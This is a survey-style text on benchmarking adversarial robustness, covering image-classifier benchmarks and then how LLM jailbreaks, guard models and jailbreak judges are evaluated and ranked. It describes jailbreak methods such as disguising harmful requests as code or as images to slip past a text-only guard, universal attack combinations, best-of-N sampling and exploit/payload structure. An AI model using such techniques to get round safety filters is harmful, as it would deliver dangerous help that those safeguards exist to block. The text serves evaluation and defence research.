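The original benchmark summarises a model in one number, the mUAR, which is the model's average UAR over six attacks. Elastic is one of them. The others limit the sum of all pixel changes (L1), alter the image in its compressed JPEG form, or add fog, snow or a patterned noise called Gabor noise.

The most important ImageNet-UA result is that training against stronger L-infinity attacks, the standard kind that limits how much each pixel may change, can make a model less robust to unforeseen attacks. As the training limit rose to 4/255, the model's UAR against L-infinity and its mean score over the unforeseen attacks both improved. Raising the limit from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the UAR against L-infinity from 72.1 to 88.1 but cut the mean over the unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

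A researcher who tested only against L-infinity would therefore have chosen the second model for its 16-point lead, even though it was 10.5 points worse against unfamiliar attacks. A stronger L-infinity attack would not have corrected this choice, because the second model's lead on the known attack may be entirely real and its weakness is to changes that the test did not allow. The researchers suggest that training at large limits fits the model to L-infinity changes and makes it generalise less well.

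Training against L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change, worked better. It raised the mUAR from 14.0 for an undefended model to 50.7, with gains against every attack except fog. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training doubled the computing power needed and raised the mUAR only to 50.9.

Models trained on two attacks at once often did worse on each than models trained on that attack alone, so training on every known attack is not a simple substitute for generalising to unforeseen ones. The best of the three models trained on both L-infinity and Elastic scored 65 against Elastic, while a model trained on Elastic alone scored 91. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations into the training images, improved robustness to unforeseen attacks without any adversarial training. It raised a standard network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary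 images.

### The 2023 revision

Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark around 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack alters an image through a set of adjustable quantities, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and uses PGD to search for the most damaging values. The test consists of eight attacks, namely JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Designers may tune a defence on the other eleven but may not use these eight, and they must let the attacks compute gradients. The revision also moved from 100 classes to the full ImageNet.

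The biggest change to the scoring was to drop the divisor, so the new score, UA2, is the model's average accuracy over the eight attacks. Each attack comes at three strengths, and the main score uses the middle one, where a human study checked that the images kept their meaning.

| Model | Accuracy against L-infinity, limit 4/255 | UA2 | Accuracy against JPEG | Accuracy against Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
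| DINOv2 (large) | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |
| ConvNeXt (base), trained against L-infinity | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 (large), no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ConvNeXt-V2 has no measurable robustness to L-infinity attacks, yet its score on the other attacks is within about three points of that of a model trained to resist L-infinity attacks. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, scores higher than both. These networks differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it does show that a good L-infinity score doesn't reliably predict accuracy under the other attacks. The adversarially trained model classifies 58% of images correctly under the attack it was trained on and 2.5% under Kaleidoscope,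 which overlays coloured polygons.

Among ResNet-50 models, L2 training again did better than L-infinity training, with a UA2 of 13.9% against 10.0%. The revision does not retest the original's most striking result. Its L-infinity models were trained with limits only up to 8, and UA2 was still rising at that point, from 7.9% at a limit of 4 to 10.0% at 8.

Without the divisor, a UA2 of 27.7% means that the model is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time under these attacks, which is closer to what someone assessing risk wants to know than a ratio is. But the score doesn't show whether any defence could have done much better, because an attack that ruins most pictures lowers the average in the same way as one that exposes a fixable weakness.

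### Knowledge sets and the competitiveness ratio

The rule that designers may not use the test attacks is one case of something more general, which Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, set out formally. Let K be the set of attacks in the test. The designer's knowledge set, K_learner, contains the attacks that the designer may use information about when building the model. There are three settings:

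- **Full knowledge.** The two sets are the same. Most research on adversarial training works this way.
- **Partial knowledge.** The sets overlap but are not the same. Dai and colleagues put the problem of unforeseen attacks here.
- **No knowledge.** The sets have nothing in common. An example is a designer who prepares for changes too small to see, when the attacker will in fact stick a conspicuous patch on the image.

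MultiRobustBench considers partial knowledge more realistic than no knowledge for image classifiers, since an attacker who has new methods can still use the old ones. This seems right. All three settings describe what the designer knows, but the evaluator knows all of K in each, so even a no-knowledge test is an oracle-style evaluation.

The same attack at two strengths counts as two members of K. Training a model on L2 changes of up to 0.5 and testing it on changes of up to 2.5 is therefore a case of partial knowledge, even though the designer knew the attack method. The term covers both this fairly mild surprise and the much greater one of an entirely new kind of attack.

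Dai and colleagues score a model h with a competitiveness ratio. For a single attack P at a single strength, it is

CR(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

Here acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) is the best accuracy any model could achieve under that attack. Nobody knows that best accuracy, so MultiRobustBench substitutes the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on P. The average score is the mean of these ratios over all attacks in K, and the worst-case score is the lowest ratio.

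For the invented model in the Elastic example, the six ratios are 93.1, 84.1, 57.6, 26.5, 8.8 and 4.4. Their average is 45.8 and the worst case is 4.4, compared with a UAR of 54.9. UAR is higher because it adds up the accuracies before dividing. The weak distortions, where all accuracies are high, then dominate both sums, and the model's collapse at the largest size has little effect. Dai and colleagues criticise mUAR because the difficulty of each kind of attack can still bias it. That objection seems weak, because UAR already divides by a separate reference for each kind. Their ratio differs mainly in giving every strength equal weight.

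Their reason for dividing at all is better. Suppose the test includes one attack so severe that even the best model can only guess. Without a divisor, that attack would set every model's worst-case score, and the scores would not measure how well the models handle the other attacks.

### Sixteen defences against 180 attacks

MultiRobustBench tests 16 published defences on CIFAR-10. Each defence faces 180 attacks (nine kinds at 20 strengths each), for a total of 2,880 evaluations. Three kinds limit pixel changes by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance. Of the other six, one shifts colours, two move pixels, two alter the image's JPEG form, and one limits the change by LPIPS, a distance measure designed to match human perception. None of the defences was trained on all of these attacks.

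| | Best average ratio | Best worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.76 | 3.30 |
| Attacks used in training | L1, L2 and L-infinity | LPIPS |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 88.87% | 72.47% |

In the worst case, all 16 models did worse than random guessing, which gets about 10% of images right on CIFAR-10's ten classes whatever the attacker does. The reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the best model's ratio of 3.30 means that it got at most 3.3% right under the attack that hurt it most. It is possible to resist this attack, since a ResNet-18 trained on it was about 30 times as accurate.

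The true worst case is probably even lower. The worst-case ratio is based on the same attack for every image, but a real attacker could choose a different one for each, as in AutoAttack's combined score.

Ranking models by the worst-case ratio alone would be a mistake, however. A program that labels every picture "cat" gets 10% right under any attack and would beat all 16 defences by that measure. Dai and colleagues saw something similar during training. An untrained network in effect guesses, so it starts with about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack, and its worst-case score falls as it learns to classify images. The three defences with the best worst-case ratios also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images.

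The average and the worst case often moved in different directions. In models trained with LPIPS attacks, more training raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because the models got worse against Elastic. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average but left the worst case about the same. Larger networks generally had lower ratios than smaller ones, although RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader is a very large network. Advice drawn from tests against a single known attack may therefore not apply here.

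### How unforeseen a published attack can be

Held-out attacks can reveal failures on changes that AutoAttack doesn't search, as they did for the L-infinity models. But such tests have several limits as evidence about future attacks.

The average in MultiRobustBench depends on which attacks are included. A third of them are L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks on pixels, and 13 of the 16 defences had trained on at least one of these. A list with more warping and fewer pixel attacks would probably have produced lower averages and perhaps a different leader. The average also treats every attack as equally likely, which is an odd assumption when an attacker can choose which one to use. The worst-case ratio is more reliable in this respect because adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. The score of 3.30 is therefore an upper limit on what that defence would score on any list that adds attacks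 to this one.

Another problem is that an attack is no longer unforeseen once anyone can download it. Three of the nine kinds of attack in MultiRobustBench (Elastic and the two JPEG attacks) came from the original 2019 ImageNet-UA code. Both benchmarks specify what designers may and may not know, but nobody can check what a designer looked at. Designers can also publish whichever version of a defence scores best on the test, as they can with AutoAttack. The revised ImageNet-UA includes eleven other attacks for tuning, which reduces the temptation to use the test attacks. But the same team built those eleven on the same plan as the eight in the test, so a defence tuned on them is better prepared for the test than it would be for an attack designed by someone else.

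A UAR of 100 means that a model did as well as a defence trained on the attack, and that defence may be poor. At the largest JPEG distortion, the best model trained on the attack classified only 1.1% of images correctly. A model that matched it at all six distortion sizes would score 100 and still be almost always wrong at the largest. Both accuracies in the ratio are also only upper limits on true robustness, so the ratio can be too high or too low. If the tested model masks its gradients, the ratio will overstate its robustness.

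Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the 3.30. They think no single model is likely to become reasonably robust to all current and future kinds of attack, and propose judging a defence partly by how quickly its designers can update it when a new attack appears. Testing on held-out attacks cannot measure this, because all of those attacks exist before the test begins.

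### When the tested defence gets the information

In UAR, the informed model appears openly in the divisor. A different problem arises when an evaluator gives the defence under test information about the attack. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen with language models.

An attacker may disguise a harmful request, for instance by rewriting it as a programming exercise. A deployed defence receives only the disguised version. The evaluator's files also contain the original request, and the evaluator can feed that to the defence by mistake or by convention. Zhang and colleagues call this a grant. (They avoid the word "oracle" because other researchers use "jailbreak oracle" for something unrelated.)

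They tested WildGuard, a guard model that reads incoming text and blocks harmful requests, in front of two open models that accept text and images. When WildGuard blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the main model never answers, so the guard's refusals are easy to count separately from the main model's. The counts below are per 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard read | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the main model | Guard's share of refusals |
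|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Placeholder text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |

Attacks succeeded on 1% of requests when the guard read the original request, on 25% to 48% when it read what the attacker had sent, and on 39% to 60% with no guard. The guard therefore lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read the attacker's text, compared with 38 to 59 when it read the original. The result from reading the original would be a reasonable divisor for a score like UAR. The guard blocks 28 requests where a fully informed guard blocks 98, so it would score about 29 out of 100. Reporting the 98 as the guard's own performance would be a mistake.

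The bottom row shows a different weakness that attackers can exploit in practice. WildGuard reads only text, so it blocked all 100 requests sent as text but none of the same requests sent as pictures of words. InternVL3-8B, one of the two main models, refused 91 of the 100 picture requests by itself. The total was therefore 91 with WildGuard and 100 with a guard that also reads images, which made the two guards look almost equally good. When the guards protected Pixtral-12B, which refuses much less, image attacks succeeded 59% of the time with WildGuard and 2% with the image-reading guard. A ranking based on total refusals can depend heavily on which model the guards protect.

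How much a grant inflates the score depends on how the defence uses the text. These are the attack success rates for three defences on InternVL3-8B, with requests disguised as code:

| Defence | No defence | Defence reads the original request | Defence reads what the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57% | 1% | 48% |
| ECSO | 50% | 12% | 48% |
| SemanticSmooth | 57% | 3% | 2% |

SemanticSmooth has the main model answer several paraphrases of the prompt, then picks an answer by majority vote. It uses the original prompt only when picking among the finished answers, so the original prompt makes almost no difference.

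ECSO works on prompts that include an image, so its tests attached an unrelated one, which is why its starting figure differs. It asks the model whether its own first answer was harmful and, if so, replaces the image with a written description and has the model answer again. Giving the original request to the harm check alone changed almost nothing, while giving it to the final answering step alone cut attack success from 48% to 30% on InternVL3-8B and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral-12B. Zhang and colleagues had predicted before running the test that the original request would help mainly at the harm check. Attack success fell because the evaluation had removed the disguise and the model was answering a plain harmful request it could already refuse, not because ECSO had become better at detecting attacks.

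The largest difference appeared on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ECSO seemed to reduce attack success by 63 percentage points with the original request but by only 3 with the attacker's text, a drop that could easily be chance. The two measurements were taken on different days, so the hosted model may have changed in between. When the team repeated four such comparisons and collected both versions together, the gaps were still 23 to 49 points.

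### Why a stronger attack would miss this

Stronger attacks exposed most of the earlier faulty evaluations, but they wouldn't expose the fault here. An evaluator who supplies the original request replaces the deployed system, m, with another system, m′, which receives the request both with and without its disguise. Attacking m′ as hard as possible reveals only the adversarial risk of m′, L(m′), and L(m) may be far higher.

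When WildGuard reads the original request instead of the disguised one, it blocks 98 of the 100 requests however the attacker rewrites them, so even a perfect attacker could succeed on at most two. An evaluator who ran a long adaptive search against this set-up would find almost no successful attacks and conclude that the guard was excellent. The deployed guard would still let through about 70 of the same 100 disguised requests, leaving the main model to refuse them or not. An evaluator can expose the fault by checking which text each part of the defence reads, then running the same attack again with the text that the attacker sent.

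This is an easy mistake to make. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other published testing tools and of a widely used benchmark for attacks through images. The benchmark stores the original request beside the text that the attacker sends, without labelling either. One of the tools already keeps the two apart and documents the difference, which is the fix they recommend. They found no published result that this error had inflated, and the only confirmed cases are their own measurements. It is unknown how common the error is, partly because papers rarely state what the defence was allowed to read.

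## Ranking deployed language models: the 2026 AI Security Leaderboard

Companies usually protect the language models they sell with several defences, and outsiders can only send requests and read the replies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ranked four such models by how easily its attacks broke them. Like AutoAttack, the test uses one fixed set of attacks on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

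### The fixed pool of attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and asked one experienced tester to assemble another 500 from components that tend to work. The tester did not tailor these 500 to any particular model.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half make the harmful purpose obvious. To save money, FAR.AI ran each combination through up to three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

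1. It tried 8 requests, and the combination had to succeed on at least 4.
2. It tried 24 different requests, and the combination had to succeed on at least 12.
3. It tried all 72 requests, and the combination had to succeed on at least 54, or 75%.

FAR.AI calls a combination that passes the third round a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The earlier rounds should eliminate few combinations that would pass the third, because one that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first round and a much lower chance of failing the second.

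### Results

The counts below include every combination that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
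| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Grok was weaker than Gemini under both searches, but expert guidance raised the rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Random search therefore ranked the two models correctly, but its 1.8% rate for Gemini badly understated that model's vulnerability. The ratio of Grok's rate to Gemini's also fell, from 3.5 under random search to 1.7 under expert guidance.

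The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for their random-search success rates run from about 5% to 8% for Grok and about 1% to 3% for Gemini. But both searches drew on the same 67 components and found largely the same weak points. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains. The order of the models therefore held under a more skilful choice of components, but this doesn't show that it would hold under a different kind of attack, which is what overturned several rankings of image defences.

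The test cannot rank the two models that scored zero against each other, but they seem to have reached that score in different ways. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests with no jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every one before the model could answer. OpenAI's service blocked at least 80% of the biological and cyber requests but fewer than 20% in the other domains, where most refusals came from the model itself.

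The average costs are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate, which accounts for many successful combinations being near-duplicates, is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. It excludes biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

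The two methods give different results for where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average cost of just $24 for cyberattacks, but under the second method cyberattacks are the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The $14,000 is a statistical bound for someone who searches the same pool at random, and a cleverer search might cost much less.

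### What a pass leaves open

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and revise the prompt, because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with perfect scores. Adaptive attacks have later broken many defences that did almost as well against fixed attacks, and the leaderboard does not show whether these two models would resist them better.

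There is some reason to doubt that these two models would resist attacks indefinitely. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that every frontier model the institute tested could be jailbroken. The effort varied widely, and for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The talk does not cover these two models, but it describes the same pattern of better defences that still fail against a persistent expert.

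FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", but that failing it shows a lack of state-of-the-art security. The second claim seems right, since Grok and Gemini failed against attacks that two competitors' products had stopped.

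The standard may become easier to pass without models becoming much safer. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, but a company could now block these particular combinations and little else. FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

It also promised to add new models as they appear. The second version of the report still covers the same four, although all four companies have since released newer models. Such rankings can change quickly. According to *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), an August bulletin from the security company F5, Claude Fable 5 entered F5's own ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. But on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which covers more recent models, Grok 4.7 High is third, four places above Claude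 Fable 5.1.

The leaderboard also leaves out models whose parameters anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of that model to write most of the leaderboard's harmful requests. FAR.AI argues in the announcement that attackers will look for the weakest model they can reach, which may well not be on the leaderboard.

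### Two conditions for comparing success rates

FAR.AI's comparison is more careful than most. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) should meet. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients.

Their first condition, conceptual coherence, requires the two underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, would be uninformative however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each reported rate to accurately measure the probability it stands for. The requests must represent the harmful requests the evaluator has in mind, and the judge must agree closely with the ideal success criterion.

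Requests can fail this condition before any judge sees a response. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The jailbreak study had nevertheless treated a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence of a serious weakness.

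FAR.AI's requests are much better. Two outside experts reviewed each of the technical ones, though they agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains. FAR.AI also asked the four models to classify all 360 requests. In all but one of the 1,440 cases, the model labelled the request harmful or refused to deal with it.

The comparison is also largely coherent, because every model faced the same combinations, requests, judge and pass marks. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first round at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok and Gemini used a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting put the two best performers at a disadvantage and cannot explain their lead.

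### One attempt or the best of many

Evaluators most often break the coherence condition by counting attempts differently, as with Generation Exploitation. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected ASR is 1% with one attempt per request, but about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) for a persistent attacker whose best of 100 independent attempts counts.

Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Two invented models show why:

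| Model | ASR with one attempt | ASR with the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A has a 1% chance of complying with any request, each time. | 1% | 63% |
| B always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest. | 5% | 5% |

Model A looks safer when an attacker gets one attempt, but model B looks far safer when the attacker gets 100. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of attacker matters before ranking the models.

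Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 at 49 sampling settings, drawing 49 responses per request at each setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings became more random, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

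Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which follows new models as they appear, avoids the ambiguity by specifying that it reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. The two figures are comparable, but they don't measure how either model would fare against someone who tries 100 times.

FAR.AI's rule is unusually strict towards the attacker because one combination must work on three-quarters of a domain's requests. Suppose every combination worked on a different 20% of requests, chosen at random. FAR.AI would find no universal jailbreaks, yet an attacker who tried ten combinations on each request would get answers to about 89% of them. A model with a count of zero may therefore still give harmful answers. When FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6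 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave at least one harmful answer to one request, Grok 4.5 did so for 15, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

### How judges change levels and rankings

Even if two evaluators count attempts the same way, their judges may disagree about which responses are successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it reports. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

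| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same 596 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The last three judges are general-purpose language models that Gao instructed to grade responses. They are small, and Gao did not tune the instructions, so better models and instructions might give much more accurate grades. But a paper that used the weakest judge would have reported one-fifteenth of the real success rate.

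The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human majority on 90% of these responses. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), an audit that collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier's accuracy on responses to plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Three other judges were also often close to guessing. Performance varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request. Combining several judges did not fix this because they tended to make the same mistakes.

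Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so judges could be better than chance on ordinary responses. The audit does show that reported successes need checking, because people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful.

A ranking can go wrong when the judge's mistakes differ from model to model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges identical responses from two Llama models under the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack. These are the success rates according to one human annotator and two of the judges:

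| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show almost no difference between the models. The classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed successful requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less safe, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, the difference with the classifier could be due to chance, but the difference with OpenAI Moderation probably isn't.

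Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. One judge may count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, while another may count only those that could do damage. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing and found that five had developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. Large differences between attacks are safer to rely on. All eight judges agreed that a second attack, which alters the model's internal signals, was far stronger than the first, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

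Counting the best of many attempts makes false positives much more damaging. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals at random. With 100 attempts per request, the evaluator will report an ASR of about 63% instead of 0%. Schwinn and colleagues found a real example in Best-of-N, an attack that may sample up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest when they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack.

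FAR.AI's judge combines three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At a 2.3% rate, random false positives have practically no chance of producing the 54 successes out of 72 required for a universal jailbreak.

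The missed successes matter more. For Gemini, the judge missed 24.7% of them, so a combination that worked on every request would score about 75% on average, right at the pass mark. In biology the judge missed a third, so a perfect jailbreak would average only 67%. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok or Gemini. Filters are probably a bigger reason, since both services blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model could answer. The judge's miss rate may also be lower for the strongest jailbreaks, which tend to produce clearer answers. Ten expert-guided combinations did pass the biology test on an older model, Grok 4.3.

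Timm and colleagues argue that judge error does not affect their ranking because the error rates are similar across models. The rates are similar for Gemini and Grok 4.3, on which the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successes. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they checked 200 responses from earlier models and found no real successes, so they could not calculate a miss rate. Still, if the judge had been missing many successes on those models, the sample would probably have contained some. Judge error alone is also very unlikely to explain a gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

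### What a single success rate leaves out

Two models can have the same attack success rate (ASR) and very different weaknesses. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks by ASR alone. Its alternative, Security Cube, also measures how consistently an attack works, how well it transfers to other models and the resources it needs. For defences, it measures the effect on ordinary tasks and the extra computation.

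They tested 13 attacks on ten models, including these three from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Average ASR over 13 attacks | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 9.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 1.0% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% | 27.0% | 64.0% |

Claude and Gemini have almost the same average attack success rate (ASR), but GPTFuzzer rarely worked on Claude and usually worked on Gemini, while ReNeLLM did the opposite. Of the three models, o1-mini is the safest by average ASR and Gemini the least safe, but Gemini is the safest when each model is ranked by the attack that succeeded most often against it. This second ranking is more relevant when an attacker can choose the method, though it covers only these 13 attacks.

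Attacks are just as hard to rank with one number. ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR over the ten models, 66.6%, but its results varied the most when Xu and colleagues repeated it on the same question. LLM-Adaptive averaged 57.7% and gave the most consistent results, but it used about 444,000 tokens per harmful goal. CodeAttacker averaged 54.6%, was nearly as consistent, and used fewer than 900 tokens per goal. Someone with a small budget would probably prefer CodeAttacker even though its ASR is 12 points below ReNeLLM's. Consistency means little by itself, because an attack that failed every time would get a perfect consistency score.

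FAR.AI's leaderboard reports costs and separate results for each of the five domains, but it includes no harmless requests. A service that refused everything would therefore tie with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A biologist or security engineer choosing between models would also want to know how much legitimate work each one blocks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that weighs refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones.

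The leaderboard also gives every universal jailbreak the same weight. FAR.AI's judge checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether its instructions are correct or would help a real attacker. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grades would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

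## Testing against attacks that arrive after the defence is fixed

FAR.AI took most of its attack components from public sources, so the companies could have prepared for them. Evaluators can test a defence against attacks its designers could not have seen by sorting old attacks by date, training the defence on only the early ones and testing it on the later ones. They can also freeze a defence and invite people to break it. Both methods are time-ordered evaluations, in which everything the designers learn from comes before everything in the test.

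### Ten months of jailbreaks in date order

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, and used them to test detectors that screen prompts before the chatbot answers.

Each jailbreak consists of an exploit, which is reusable text meant to defeat a model's safety training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from internet forums and similar sites. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have sent each day. For these, the researchers took 76 exploits from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day. They weighted some draws towards the exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and others towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest tricks. They gave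 nearly every exploit its own payload, so a detector could not succeed by memorising harmful requests.

Training on the first month alone excludes exploits that nobody was using yet. If a researcher ignored the dates and trained on a random tenth of the data, the detector would see nearly every common exploit before the test, because the same exploits keep coming back. Each of the 76 appears about 39 times on average, and an exploit with 39 copies has about a 2% chance (0.9³⁹) of being absent from a random tenth.

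Piet and colleagues trained a detector on that month and left it unchanged for the next nine. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The miss rate on new exploits was probably higher, because the later months also contain many old ones. The detector was a version of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so the underlying model's training text may have included jailbreaks from late 2023, making them easier to detect.

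Retraining almost eliminated the decline. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels without human checking. Over the nine months, the weekly versions missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged detector missed 4.2%. Training on human labels did no better. As with the unchanged detector, the researchers tested each version only on prompts that arrived after its training.

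The method works only while attacks change slowly enough for last week's detector to label this week's attacks correctly. It also needs an accurate detector to start from. With one week of human labels instead of a month, and a looser false-alarm limit of 0.3%, weekly retraining missed 2.7% of jailbreaks. Monthly retraining missed 4.4%, almost the same as the 4.5% missed by a detector that was never retrained.

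### Attacks that look like nothing before them

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a separate method called active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. Check whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, and ignore the prompt if it isn't.
2. Use a language model to separate the suspected exploit from its payload.
3. Insert ten other harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, and send the results to a small model.
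4. Report a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm.

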